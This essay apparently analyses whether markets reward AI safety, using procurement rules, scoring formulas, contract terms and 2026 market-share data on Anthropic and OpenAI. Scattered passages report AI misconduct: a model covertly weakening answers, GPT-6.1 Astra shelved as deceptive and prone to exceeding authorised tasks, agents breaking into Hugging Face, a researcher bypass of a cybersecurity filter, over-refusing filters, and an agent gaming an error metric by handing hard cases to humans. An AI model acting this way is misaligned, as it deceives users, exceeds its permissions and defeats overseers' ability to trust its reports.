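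Neither result isolates the effect of safety on buyers' choices. A company that stays with Opus at $20 when GLM costs $4.40 may want better code, faster support, a contract under American law or a supplier outside China. A company that sends its routine work to GLM may have decided that an error there would do little damage. That is a sensible way to treat safety that protects the buyer, and the company might still refuse to take the same risk with its payments.

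Ramp also argued that the American developers were not losing much business, because they would otherwise have cut prices broadly. That argument is weaker now. Anthropic lowered the price of its top model by 20% in November, Google sold its newest models at half price for their first weeks, and Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth of what Haiku 4.5 did for all but very long prompts. Some of these cuts could reflect cheaper computing rather than competition. But lower prices leave less money for safety work unless they bring in enough new customers to make up the difference.

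## What businesses and governments require when they buy AI

A bank can question an AI developer, test its model for months and negotiate the contract, while a student sees the same price list but has none of these options. At each stage, a safety margin can help the developer win the sale or justify a higher price. How much the margin earns depends on how the buyer counts safety. If safety is a *condition of entry*, the buyer excludes suppliers that fall short and treats the rest as equal on safety. If it is a *scored criterion*, the buyer gives more points for more safety, and those points can make up for a higher price.

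### From questionnaire to contract

*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of chief information officers for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that companies now buy AI models much as they buy other software, with checklists and close attention to price. Many use public benchmarks to narrow the field and then run their own trials. *Enterprise AI vendor selection framework*, a guide from the consultancy Atonement Licensing, describes shortlisting two or three suppliers and running a 60-day pilot before signing a contract.

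| Stage | What the manager does | How safety counts |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Asks where the company's data goes and who can read it | Condition of entry |
| Legal review | Checks privacy, liability and permitted uses | Condition of entry |
| Certificates | Asks for proof of a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Condition of entry |
| Trial | Runs both agents on the company's own invoices | Earns points if failures show up |
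| Scoring | Weighs the results against the price | Earns points if safety has a weight |
| Contract | Negotiates audits, compensation and notice of changes | Changes what each supplier expects to pay later |

The first three stages can even work against a safer newcomer, which has to go through every check the company's existing supplier has already passed. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, 65% preferred established suppliers where they had the choice. The executives cited trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement.

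A trial rewards only the safety that buyers can see during it. If a company puts 500 payments a month through each agent for 60 days, then at the earlier error rates it would expect an average of 0.5 errors from the safer agent (one in 2,000 payments) and one error from the compliant agent (one in 1,000), a difference far too small to notice. The same trial is long enough to show a misuse filter refusing legitimate requests, so it tends to count against the filter.

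### What a point of safety is worth

Suppose the manager scores each agent out of 10 on capability, price, support and safety, with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The price score is 10 times the lowest bid divided by the supplier's own bid. The two agents tie on capability and support, but the safer one scores 9 for safety and the other scores 7. With a weight of 10%, that two-point lead adds 0.2 points to the safer agent's total.

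If the rival makes the lowest bid, $1 million, it scores 10 on price, which adds 3 to its total. The safer supplier can give up 0.2 of those 3 points and still tie. Its price score can therefore fall to 9.33, which corresponds to a bid of about $1.071 million, or 7% more. In general, the most it can add to the rival's price is

w × d / (10 × v − w × d)

where w is the weight of safety, v the weight of price and d the lead in the safety score.

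| Tender | Most the safer supplier can add to its rival's price |
|---|---|
| Safety 10%, price 30% | 7.1% |
| Safety 20%, price 30% | 15.4% |
| Safety 10%, price 60% | 3.4% |
| As in the first row, but a third supplier with no chance of winning bids $800,000 | 9.1% |
| As in the first row, but the safer agent scores half a point less on capability | 0% |
| Safety is only a condition of entry, and both agents meet it | 0% |

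The third bid, which has no chance of winning, helps the safer supplier because it lowers the other two bids' price scores and narrows the gap between them. Over-refusal hurts the safer supplier. Capability has four times the weight of safety here, so losing half a point of capability to blocked answers cancels a two-point lead in safety.

A minimum safety requirement can still be profitable for a supplier that meets it if rivals don't. If the manager required a safety score of at least 8, the $1 million bid would be disqualified. If the next qualified supplier were equally good and charged $1.3 million, the safer supplier could charge almost that much. This advantage lasts only until the rivals also reach 8, and scoring above 8 earns nothing more, as with a pass-or-fail certificate.

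The weights may also have little to do with how much harm a safer agent would prevent. Two extra points for safety are worth $71,000 in this tender whether the safer agent would save the company $20,000 or $500,000. If the manager awards those points for well-written answers to a questionnaire, a supplier may find it cheaper to hire a good writer than to improve its agent.

### What business buyers say and what they do

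Buyers rank data protection near the top in surveys, but the surveys contain very little about other kinds of safety. Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority* is a poll of 70 people who each chose one priority "aside from cost". The research firm Futurum asked about criteria for selecting a supplier. Willison (2024) quotes an older survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, about why organisations switched language models.

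| Survey | Answers in order |
|---|---|
| Gartner, top priority | Performance and accuracy 36%, integration 29%, data privacy and security 23%, scalability 7% |
| Futurum, selection criteria | Technical expertise 52%, data handling and privacy 51%, price 45% |
| Menlo Ventures (2024), reasons for changing model | Security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42%, expanded capabilities 41% |

Menlo's top answer is limited evidence that safety sells, because it combined security with safety. A buyer afraid of leaks and a buyer afraid of AI-assisted bioterrorism would both have chosen it. Only five points separate the four answers. Gartner's poll had no option for misuse safeguards or for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend. A buyer who cared about either would have had to choose "other", as 1% did.

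Data security and accuracy protect the buyer, so these answers fit the prediction that customers pay for their own protection first. But the reward for accuracy may be shrinking. Wang and colleagues report that by May 2025, security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability, because buyers had come to trust the models more. One executive told them that most models now perform well enough for most tasks, which makes price more important.

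Menlo's later research concludes that performance drives companies' decisions about changing models. In June and July 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies that build AI applications. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had not changed models and only 11% had changed suppliers. The 11% probably understates how easily companies can move work between suppliers, since 81% of the large companies in the 2026 Andreessen Horowitz survey were using or testing at least three families of models. Such a company can shift spending to a safer model without dropping a supplier.

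Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, and in its research each firm ranks the company it invested in first among business customers. Menlo includes start-ups, while Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only large companies. Andreessen Horowitz also drew its respondents from a vendor's database rather than a random sample, and they may be unusually advanced in their use of AI. Both firms agree that Anthropic gained customers mainly because its models became more capable, especially at coding, and their agreement is more informative than either ranking.

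Lightspeed, another investor in Anthropic, gives a different explanation in *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025). It argues that large organisations pay "substantial premiums" for AI they can trust, and that Anthropic's coding tool grew so quickly because companies trusted it not to corrupt their code. The article gives no prices for comparable products, so it can't show that buyers pay a premium. Its main precedent is Rubrik, a data-backup company whose revenue passed $1 billion after it built security into its product. Rubrik's customers were paying to recover their own data after an attack, so the case shows at most that markets reward safety that protects the buyer.

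Much spending on AI skips the stages in the first table. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users rather than central procurement, compared with 7% for ordinary software. The estimate combines a survey of about 500 American decision-makers with Menlo's own model of the market. If employees' personal subscriptions count too, the share may be close to 40%. An engineer who buys a coding tool without going through procurement doesn't send the vendor a security questionnaire first. The company may review the tool later, but by then hundreds of employees may depend on it, and a safer rival has to be worth the trouble of switching.

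Companies also prefer to avoid committing to one AI developer. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises them to resist long contracts and consider using several models. Doing so makes it easier to move work to a safer developer, but it also means a developer planning two years of safety work can't count on today's customers to pay for it.

### What public buyers add to the law

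Governments have a better reason than most customers to pay for safety that protects third parties, because they would bear much of the cost of an epidemic or an attack on the power grid and they answer to the people who would be hurt. They can also put requirements into their contracts without passing a law. But government purchases are a small part of the market. Tully and colleagues put 2025 spending on AI applications made for government at $350 million, about 1% of the $37 billion that companies spent on generative AI.

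The Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to test AI systems before awarding a contract wherever practicable. Contracts must let the agency keep evaluating the system afterwards, with test data that the supplier can't see. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits or medical care, contracts must also ensure compliance with minimum risk-management practices. No law gives every customer these rights, so they go beyond what regulation requires.

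But the memorandum makes most of this a condition of the contract rather than a factor in choosing the winning bid. Its suggested criteria for comparing bids are compatibility with other systems, good documentation, open-source licences and fair pricing. An agency may also score bids on safety, but the suggested criteria don't include it.

A second memorandum, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its risks, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may use the answers to compare bids only if they announced suitable criteria in the tender. The Department of Energy (2026) has passed these rules on to its own buyers. The Defense Department issued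 contract templates for them in October, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

Truthfulness overlaps with the kind of safety that protects buyers, because an agency that acts on a false answer suffers for it. Other parts of the memorandum could worry a cautious developer. An agency that wants more detail may ask which outputs the safety filters restrict, and what the developer changed to comply with any government other than the federal one, including California or the EU. The memorandum doesn't tell agencies to rate a supplier lower for its filters or for those changes.

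The most specific safety requirement comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use. Its new clause for purchases of language models took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors have seven days to tell the government about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government may test the model for safety and suspend its use at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) adds that the clause overrides a supplier's conflicting terms, and that contractors must pass it on to subcontractors who develop or run a model that processes government data. A firm that sells an agency a chatbot built on another company's model may therefore need that company's cooperation to keep the contract.

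The seven-day notice goes beyond what the law requires, since California and New York set no such deadline for warning customers. But it penalises developers whose guardrails get worse without rewarding those that start with better ones, and a developer whose guardrails were always weak has nothing to report.

Purchasing rules can also discourage safety beyond what regulation requires. GSA published the first draft of an AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), around the time of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that an earlier version would have let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", and that the June version pulled back from this. Under the earlier wording, a developer that refused some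 lawful uses, such as mass surveillance, would have had to drop the refusal or lose the sale.

In Europe, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes contract clauses that any public body can copy. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the March 2025 version as non-binding templates, one for high-risk systems and one for all other systems. The high-risk template, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), largely follows the AI Act's duties for such systems. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or later, so a city that uses the template today asks more of its supplier than the law currently does, though most of that difference will disappear when the duties apply.

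The lighter template should stay above the legal minimum for longer. It covers risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and record-keeping for systems the Act doesn't classify as high-risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. The Act recommends these measures but doesn't require them, as Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses* noted about the 2023 version of the clauses. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases to fall under the lighter version and warned that the choice between the two could be manipulated. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* suggests that private companies may copy the clauses too.

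British law lets public bodies decide how much weight to give safety when they buy AI. Under the Procurement Act 2023, they choose the "most advantageous" bid, which need not be the cheapest, using criteria that must relate to what they are buying. A benefits office could easily justify scoring a chatbot on wrong answers about benefits, but would have more trouble justifying points for the developer's safeguards against helping people make bioweapons. The government's guidelines on buying AI advise public bodies and place no duties on sellers in general.

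| Purchasing rule | Asks for more than the law requires of all sellers? | How it counts safety |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum of April 2025 | Yes: testing rights and risk practices for high-impact uses | Mostly a condition, with optional bonuses |
| US memorandum of December 2025 | Yes: truthfulness, neutrality and documents for users | A condition, unless the tender adds a score |
| GSA clause | Yes: seven-day notice of weaker guardrails | A condition |
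| EU high-risk template | Yes, until the AI Act's postponed duties apply | A condition, if the buyer adopts it |
| EU lighter template | Yes | A condition, if the buyer adopts it |
| UK purchasing law and guidelines | Only if the buyer chooses to | Either |

### Paying for safety through the contract

A buyer can reward a safer supplier without paying a higher list price by requiring an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the buyer's losses when something goes wrong. Suppose a company is choosing between two AI agents that each cost $200,000 a year. Wrong payments would cost the company an average of $20,000 a year with the safer agent and $40,000 with the one that only meets regulatory requirements. The company can require whichever supplier it chooses to repay these losses, without knowing which agent is safer. The safer developer would then keep an average of $180,000 a year, $20,000 more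 than its rival would.

A developer can also show that its agent is safer by offering an indemnity. Suppose the safer developer offers full repayment of losses for an extra $35,000 a year. It would make $15,000 a year on the offer on average, while its rival would lose $5,000 by matching it. If the rival doesn't match the offer, the manager can infer that the rival's agent is riskier, and would then pay the $35,000 to avoid an expected loss of $40,000.

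Real indemnities are narrower. Atonement Licensing's guide compares suppliers' intellectual-property indemnities, which protect customers against claims such as copyright infringement but give a developer no reason to prevent wrong payments. Suppliers limit what they will pay because a promise to cover every mistake would make some customers careless about checking the agent's work, and the two sides would argue about whose fault each error was. Under the GSA clause, for example, a contractor that loses an order through its own fault pays at most 25% of the order's value towards the cost of removing its system, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. If better safety cuts the chance of such a termination from 10% to 5%, the contractor saves at most $25,000 on average, or 1.25% of the order's value.

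*Audit rights* let the customer or an outside expert inspect and test the product, which makes hidden faults easier to find. In the earlier reputation model, if an audit raised the yearly chance of discovery from 1% to 10%, a trustworthy seller would need only a tenth of the premium. That could make safety affordable where reputation alone could not. The supplier has to pay staff to deal with the auditors, which is easier to justify when the customer is a bank than when it is a small shop.

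Regular testing also lets a customer pay for results. The April memorandum suggests quarterly evaluations and encourages performance incentives. An agency that makes 8,000 payments a month could offer a 2% bonus for each quarter with fewer than 18 payment errors. The safer agent, which averages 12 errors a quarter, would earn the bonus about 94% of the time, compared with about 9% for the compliant agent, which averages 24. The safer developer would earn about 1.7% more on average from the same contract. The memorandum warns agencies to choose such measures carefully, and in this case an agent could keep its error count down by passing every difficult invoice to a human.

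Indemnities do little to protect third parties, because victims of a pathogen attack could seldom trace it to a model. Testing is more useful for this purpose, because an auditor can try to get dangerous instructions out of a model before anyone is hurt. The GSA clause already lets the government run such a test, but the developer gains nothing from a good result unless the agency also counts it when scoring the next round of bids.

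## What happened to market share when developers added or loosened safeguards

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI between them added safeguards, loosened safeguards and turned customers away. Payments show how buyers responded to these changes, while surveys and tender rules show what buyers ask for. The responses are hard to interpret because a new safeguard usually came with a new model and a new price, and in one case a government ordered the product withdrawn within days.

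### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic promotes itself as the careful AI developer and has grown much faster than OpenAI, so it is the obvious example for anyone who argues that markets reward safety. The best public data on its growth come from the payment records of Ramp, which calculates each month the share of its American business customers that paid each developer.

| Month | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
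|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7% | – |
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The 2025 figures are from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and January's are from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Anthropic took the lead in April. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, which implies a share of about 9% in spring 2025. The August figures are from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and the latest are from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

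These are real payments, so they are better evidence than survey answers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports a sample of more than 85,000 businesses, so a change of one percentage point is about 850 firms. But the sample includes only firms that chose to use Ramp, and it gives a ten-person start-up the same weight as a bank. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two developers' revenue, so a developer could gain hundreds of small customers while its revenue fell, or lose hundreds with little effect on revenue.

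The series also seems to break between April and June. Ramp's June figures imply that each developer's share was about seven points higher in May than in April, although the share of businesses buying any AI rose by only about six points between April and October. A change in the sample or method is a more likely explanation than a sudden increase in customers for both companies. In May, VentureBeat (2026) described a sample of more than 50,000 businesses, well below the number Benaich gives. Comparisons within the period up to April, or within the period from June onwards, are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two.

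Anthropic's reputation for safety doesn't explain the timing of its growth very well. It already had that reputation in January 2025, when only 4% of Ramp customers paid the company. Its share rose fastest in early 2026, around the time it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short.

Anthropic's coding ability is a better explanation for its rise. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and the venture capital firms that studied Anthropic's rise also credited its coding ability. Product design probably helped too. Kharazian says Anthropic began with a good coding tool, Claude Code, then brought in people outside engineering with an agent called Claude Cowork. Price worked against Anthropic, since OpenAI's coding tool did the same tasks more cheaply in April and switching cost almost nothing.

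Safety may therefore have been part of what customers were paying more for. An engineer who trusts a coding agent not to delete the company's database values both quality and safety that protects the buyer, and payment records can't separate the two. The records offer less support for the idea that businesses reward a developer's concern for people other than its customers. The fastest-growing developer in October was SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, whose share rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. The July AI Safety Index had given it an F under its earlier name, xAI. The grade evidently didn't prevent this growth. But the growth started from a small base, and a business can pay several developers at once, so it wasn't a mass departure from safer rivals.

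In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic tells investors that enterprises may be drawn by its "safety-focused positioning" and that its precautions "could slow our capability gains". So safety might attract customers while holding back the quality that most of them seem to buy Claude for. Prospectuses list many things that might happen, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so these statements reveal little about the size of either effect.

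The prospectus also describes a way to fund safety even if customers don't reward it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors can't easily force it to cut safety spending. It's unclear how much profit the founders would give up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and notes that it won't slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too.

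### The refused Pentagon uses

Anthropic gave up a customer in February 2026 when it declined to supply the US government with a version of Claude that lacked guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". *Fable's Return and Fallout* explains that the label stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. The refusal was meant to protect people the government might have watched or attacked, who don't pay for Claude.

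Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, rejected Anthropic's petition against the label in June, and Fortune (2026) described the court battle as unresolved at that point. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company still listed the Pentagon among its business risks in October.

The direct loss was probably small for a company of Anthropic's size. Menlo Ventures estimates that $350 million was spent on government AI applications in 2025, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $47 billion in May 2026. But the label also covered the Pentagon's partners, and a large defence contractor may buy far more AI for its ordinary engineering than for any government project.

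Ramp's data show no sign that other businesses abandoned Anthropic. Its share rose by 14.9 points between January and April, while OpenAI's fell by 3.6. Anthropic's gain averaged about five points a month, compared with 2.8 in January alone. Some buyers may have admired Anthropic's stand or heard of the company for the first time. But coding agents also boomed in those months, and in its commentary on the April figures, Ramp discusses costs, outages and rival products rather than the Pentagon. The data also wouldn't reveal much about defence contractors, because Ramp counts each one as a single business however much it spends.

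The figures limit how much harm the refusal could have done. If it drove away many ordinary businesses, something else must have attracted even more in the same three months. A developer whose product was selling less well could not have relied on new customers to offset such losses.

### Four safeguards on one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with four safeguards that customers could notice. The table lists whom each safeguard was meant to protect and what Anthropic did about it afterwards.

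| Safeguard | Mainly protects | Who bore the burden | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on cybersecurity requests | People whose systems attackers might target | Security staff and some ordinary programmers | Stricter on 1 July, looser on 1 September |
| Filter on biology requests | The public | Doctors, students and biologists | Looser on 7 August |
| Hidden weakening of answers about building advanced AI | Disputed | AI researchers | Visible within days |
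| Keeping business customers' data for 30 days | The public, and customers whose accounts criminals steal | Banks, hospitals and law firms | Optional for eligible customers from 1 September |

When either filter detects a possible danger, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. The filters were deliberately crude. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Releasing the model earlier therefore meant refusing more harmless requests, which mostly affected biologists.

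The hidden limits caused the most anger, although Anthropic expected them to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. A paragraph in a 319-page safety document disclosed that Fable would quietly give weaker answers to requests about developing cutting-edge AI. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes complaints from AI researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour.

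By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. Tech Jack Solutions dates the change to 11 June. The company kept the restriction and gave up only the secrecy. That does little harm to outsiders, although a visible block lets a determined user see what to work around. Sales figures can't easily capture the damage to Anthropic. Customers who learn that a hidden safeguard made the product worse have a reason to be suspicious of the company's other safeguards.

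On 12 June, before any loss of customers could be measured, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including some from rivals, found the same vulnerabilities.

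Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Its developer added the filter while negotiating the end of an export order, which is closer to complying with a law than to adding safeguards voluntarily. Any loss of customers due to the filter is therefore little evidence of how the market treats voluntary safety.

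### Whether the government required data retention

Unlike that filter, the 30-day retention rule appears to have been Anthropic's own decision. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) attributes it to the Trump administration, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* presents it as part of the company's own safety work and gives a start date of 9 June, three days before the export order. The commitments to the government that Anthropic published on 30 June also do not include retention. In September the company let eligible customers out of the rule, which it could hardly have done alone if the government had imposed it.

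Anthropic had worked closely with officials in the weeks before the launch, so one of them may have privately encouraged the rule. But on the available evidence, the rule was voluntary and counts as a safety margin.

Anthropic made the rule because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and software that deletes each request after answering it can't detect the pattern. By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored data, and the company logged any access it allowed.

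Many banks and hospitals had contracts under which Anthropic stored nothing. The rule took away this protection, which they valued, mostly to protect other people. That is harder to sell to customers than an ordinary filter for third-party safety, which at worst inconveniences them, because the rule made their own data less secure, or at least harder to account for to a regulator.

### Why businesses bought so little Fable 5

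Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* published the first figures in August. Over the previous month, Fable 5 had made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, had made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on OpenAI's models. Businesses spent about three-quarters as much on Fable as on Sol.

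Ramp considered Fable the most capable model on the market and blamed its price, which was about twice Sol's. Ramp's figures imply that businesses also paid about twice as much per token for Fable as they did, on average, for Anthropic's other models. Analysts and investors also told Hammond that price was the reason, and added that older models could handle most business work.

Customers' choice of alternatives supports this. Anthropic released Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model, on 24 July, and within a month businesses were spending more on it than on Fable. In the July spending figures that Willison (2026) reproduces, the older Opus 4.8 had a 28% share and Fable had 8%. But the 30-day retention rule applied to neither Opus model, so a bank avoiding retention and a start-up avoiding Fable's price would both have ended up with Opus.

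OpenAI's customers, who weren't affected by Anthropic's safeguards, were also buying more of a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Some businesses told Ramp that they had set company-wide defaults to reduce the use of the most advanced models, because standard models did the work well enough for less money. At least part of Fable's problem was therefore customers' general reluctance to pay for expensive models.

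Competition made the price harder to defend. GPT-5.6 arrived in July, and by late August OpenAI's annualised revenue was 35% higher than at the start of the quarter, according to Hammond. But Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The difference in sales therefore can't be explained simply by the government holding up one company's model and leaving the other's alone.

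The June suspension reduced Anthropic's revenue growth that month, but the effect seems to have passed quickly. Revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July, up from $47 billion in May. Even in June, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 points in Ramp's data, while OpenAI's share fell 0.1 points. The suspension could still have reduced Fable's sales in July if customers had made other plans or feared another withdrawal. By August, the analysts and investors Hammond interviewed ranked political uncertainty below price and performance.

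Over-refusal can't account for much of the shortfall unless it drove people away from the model. Anthropic's early data showed that the filters triggered fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. If all of those sessions had stayed with Fable, its share of Anthropic's tokens would have risen from 6% to about 6.3%. Some users were probably affected more than others, since a virologist might have met the filter every day and a payroll clerk never. A block in the middle of a long coding job can also lose Fable more than that one session, and the July filter blocked more of these jobs. But the filters would have had to put off most of Fable's potential users to explain why its share was so far below Sol's.

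Data retention is harder to rule out because the requirement kept whole companies from using the models. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt them. Kharazian told Hammond that the retention requirement had hampered Fable, although Ramp had blamed only the price in its own letter that month.

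If Fable would otherwise have earned the same 23% share of its developer's revenue as Sol, the retention rule must have kept out about half of the potential spending to explain the gap. That seems too much for a sample that leans towards technology firms. If Fable would instead have matched Sol's total revenue, the rule need only have kept out a quarter, which is easier to believe. Neither comparison is a fair test, because Fable is twice the price of Sol and there's no reason to expect it to sell as well. Because the sample leans towards technology firms, Ramp's data also probably understate how much revenue Anthropic lost from banks and hospitals because of the rule.

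The evidence is therefore strongest for price, and competition from GPT-5.6 made price matter more. Data retention probably hurt market share significantly in regulated industries, though nobody has published a figure. The filters badly annoyed some users but blocked too few sessions to have had a large direct effect on overall market share.

### What happened when Anthropic loosened them

OpenAI saw a competitive opportunity and in August announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring its best models for misuse without keeping customers' prompts or the models' answers. Anthropic had meanwhile discussed the problem with more than 100 business customers. On 1 September it announced a similar system, in which the monitoring data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Eligible customers could use the new Fable 5.1 with no data retention until that system was ready.

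Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists the other changes. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Harmless questions about basic biology and medicine triggered the biology filter 85% less often than at launch. Anthropic had already made most or all of that improvement on 7 August, so we can't use September's sales to measure its effect. The company also cut the charge for rereading stored text by 75%, which lowered the cost of a typical job by about a quarter.

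These changes differ in how much risk they create for outsiders. A filter that no longer mistakes a question about blood tests for a dangerous one removes a burden from customers without helping anyone build a weapon, so both sides can gain. The cybersecurity change did partly loosen the safeguards. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code to exploit them, and finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. The new approach to retention falls between these two. Automatic monitoring continues, but by default the customer reviews suspicious activity instead of Anthropic. This works if a criminal has stolen the customer's account, but less well if the customer is responsible for the crime. Before the new system was introduced, customers without retention also lost the protection against attacks spread over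 many requests.

The business press noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic had swapped roles. In the same week, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra with its strongest cybersecurity abilities limited to trusted testers, and warned that safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* presents both companies as trying to reassure investors and governments at once.

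If safeguards cost a developer many customers, Anthropic should have gained on OpenAI afterwards. It didn't, at least by this measure.

| Period | Anthropic's change in share | OpenAI's change in share |
|---|---|---|
| June to August | +1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| August to October | +1.0 points | +0.8 points |

Anthropic's advantage in growth shrank from 1.1 percentage points to 0.2 in the two months after it loosened its safeguards. In October, spending on tokens grew by 0.5% among Anthropic's customers and 2.1% among OpenAI's. The appeal of OpenAI's strong new model probably outweighed any irritation with its safeguards.

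Ramp's count also would not change if a bank that already paid for Opus moved its work to Fable in September. Spending on Fable alone, split between regulated and other industries, would be a much better test. If retention had been the main obstacle, banks' spending should have jumped in September, while start-ups' spending should have changed mostly with the price.

Mowshowitz lists Fable's retention problem among the reasons Anthropic's revenue grew "only" 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. He also mentions unpopular Opus models, the strength of Astra and a possible summer lull, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed to the slowdown.

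Anthropic's own behaviour may be better evidence than any of these totals, because the company could see which customers had declined Fable and why. It chose to build a costly new system rather than keep the 30-day rule. Its rival had also just shown that businesses might be able to have both monitoring and privacy. Willing concludes that business customers are beginning to influence how developers design safety systems. In this case customers pressed for their own protection, and protection for the public survived where engineers found a way to provide both.

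### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI made the opposite choice a few weeks later. It cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was too deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

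This decision protected buyers more directly than Anthropic's filters did. An agent that misreports its work or goes beyond its instructions is likely to first harm the business that runs it, by paying an invoice nobody approved or changing files it was told to leave alone. The decision also protected outsiders whose systems an agent would otherwise have attacked. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, so fear of regulators and lawsuits may have mattered as much as concern for customers.

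The commercial effect in the first month was too small to see. The share of businesses paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6% in October, while Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points. OpenAI did slightly better on spending, with token sales growing 2.1%, faster than Anthropic's. Kharazian also found that the most advanced models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5%, so customers hadn't stopped buying them.

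OpenAI was in a good position to wait. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only in September, so customers who wanted a new model already had one. Average token prices also fell by 21% over the latest month, which makes it hard to tell whether slow growth in spending reflects weak demand or cheaper products. Even if OpenAI's share stayed flat, waiting could have lost it customers that GPT-6.1 would have attracted, and nobody can observe how many.

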